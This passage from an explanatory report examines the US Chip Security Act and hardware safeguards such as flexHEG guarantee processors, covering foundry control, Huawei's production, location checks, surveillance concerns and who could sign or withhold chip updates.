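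*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have a year to impose the bill's first requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department would have up to two years after enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. Buyers might therefore see no new hardware until about the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which could give a smuggler time to move chips back before inspectors arrive.

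The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about the conversation. Foster's account is consistent with Ansari's rating and with a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres.

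By 9 December 2026, the House had included the Act in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bill would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had backed the chip measures for the first time the week before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

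The Act could pay for technology that a later treaty would use, such as landmarks and secure signing keys. But it wouldn't by itself give rivals a reason to trust that technology, because its definition of a security mechanism doesn't require an open design. The US government is setting a condition that buyers must accept to get the chips, whereas a treaty would also require China to trust the device's reports.

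### Can a manufacturer leave the safeguard out?

The openness that lets rivals inspect a safeguard can also help someone remove it. A company with the RTL for a complete accelerator could delete the guarantee processor or location check, test the remaining design and send it to a foundry. An open licence couldn't prevent this, because it lets people modify the design, and a state building secret chips would ignore the licence anyway.

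FlexHEG avoids part of the problem by opening only the safeguard. The guarantee processor's RTL doesn't include the accelerator design, so no one can use it to manufacture an accelerator without the safeguard. Publishing the accelerator design too would create that risk, and how serious it is depends on who controls the factory.

| Who makes the chip | Could a state get chips without the safeguard? | Would an open accelerator design help it? |
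|---|---|---|
| A foundry that all sides inspect | Only by deceiving the inspectors | Very little |
| Its own foundry, using its own good designs | Yes | Very little |
| Its own foundry, but without good designs | Yes, but poor ones | Yes |

As long as TSMC makes nearly all advanced accelerators, an agreement could require it to reject any powerful AI chip that lacks an approved guarantee processor. A modified RTL file would then be useless without a factory willing to make the chip. An open safeguard would make the foundry's checks easier, because its engineers and the inspectors would know which circuit to look for.

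China is the main example of a state with its own foundries and chip designs. Huawei could leave a safeguard out of its chips whether or not anyone published an open accelerator design. Aarne and Petrie accept that no technical mechanism could stop a state with independent chip production from making unprotected chips. They propose registering foundries and important manufacturing equipment, inspecting them at random, and renegotiating the rules as technology changes.

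These inspections would still be necessary even though Huawei accounts for a small share of world production. A tenth of its estimated 2026 output would be equivalent to 88,000 H100s. At full speed, which no real training run reaches, these chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about a week. So a limit on individual training runs could fail even if nearly every chip in the world had a working safeguard.

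Open accelerator designs would matter most to a state that gained a capable foundry before it had experienced chip designers. No state is clearly in that position for leading AI chips today. The risk would grow if advanced manufacturing spread. Ansari warns that it may stop being possible to enforce such rules through a few factories at about the time the technology is ready.

### Surveillance, shutdown and who sets the rules

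A device that watches everything entering and leaving an accelerator could be used for spying. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even a mandatory location check could make chips and the systems they run less secure. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks based on timed messages protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. It adds that these checks would let American companies export more chips, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling.

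Petrie and colleagues similarly promise that with flexHEG, only the intended recipient could read the data, and the other side would receive a short statement instead of the records behind it. These promises are convincing only if buyers can check them. With an open guarantee processor, buyers could at least read the code that decides what leaves the chip. A buyer of a closed chip with a location check would have to take the vendor's word, as Chinese customers did in the dispute over Nvidia's H20.

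Remote shutdown worries governments even more. If one country could switch off another's accelerators, it could threaten the hospitals, banks and armies that depended on them. Ansari considers this political objection a bigger obstacle to remote disablement than the engineering. The FlexHEG design would keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

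That answers only part of the objection, because compulsory updates could also stop a chip. If a device needs a new signed update every three months, whoever signs the updates can shut it down by withholding the next one. The same paper suggests requiring several states to approve changes, so that no government could impose new rules alone. But if five states must all sign and the old rules expire, any one of them can threaten to stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If a simple majority is enough, three states could impose rules on the other two.

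Aarne and Petrie propose ways to soften this conflict. Old updates could stay valid for longer when the approvers disagree, and a baseline set of rules could serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. Some types of work could be permanently allowed, so no later update could block them. These protections would be credible to the states that negotiate them, since each could read the code and confirm that the limits were there. Countries that buy the chips but have no vote could also read the code, but they would still be bound by rules that others wrote.
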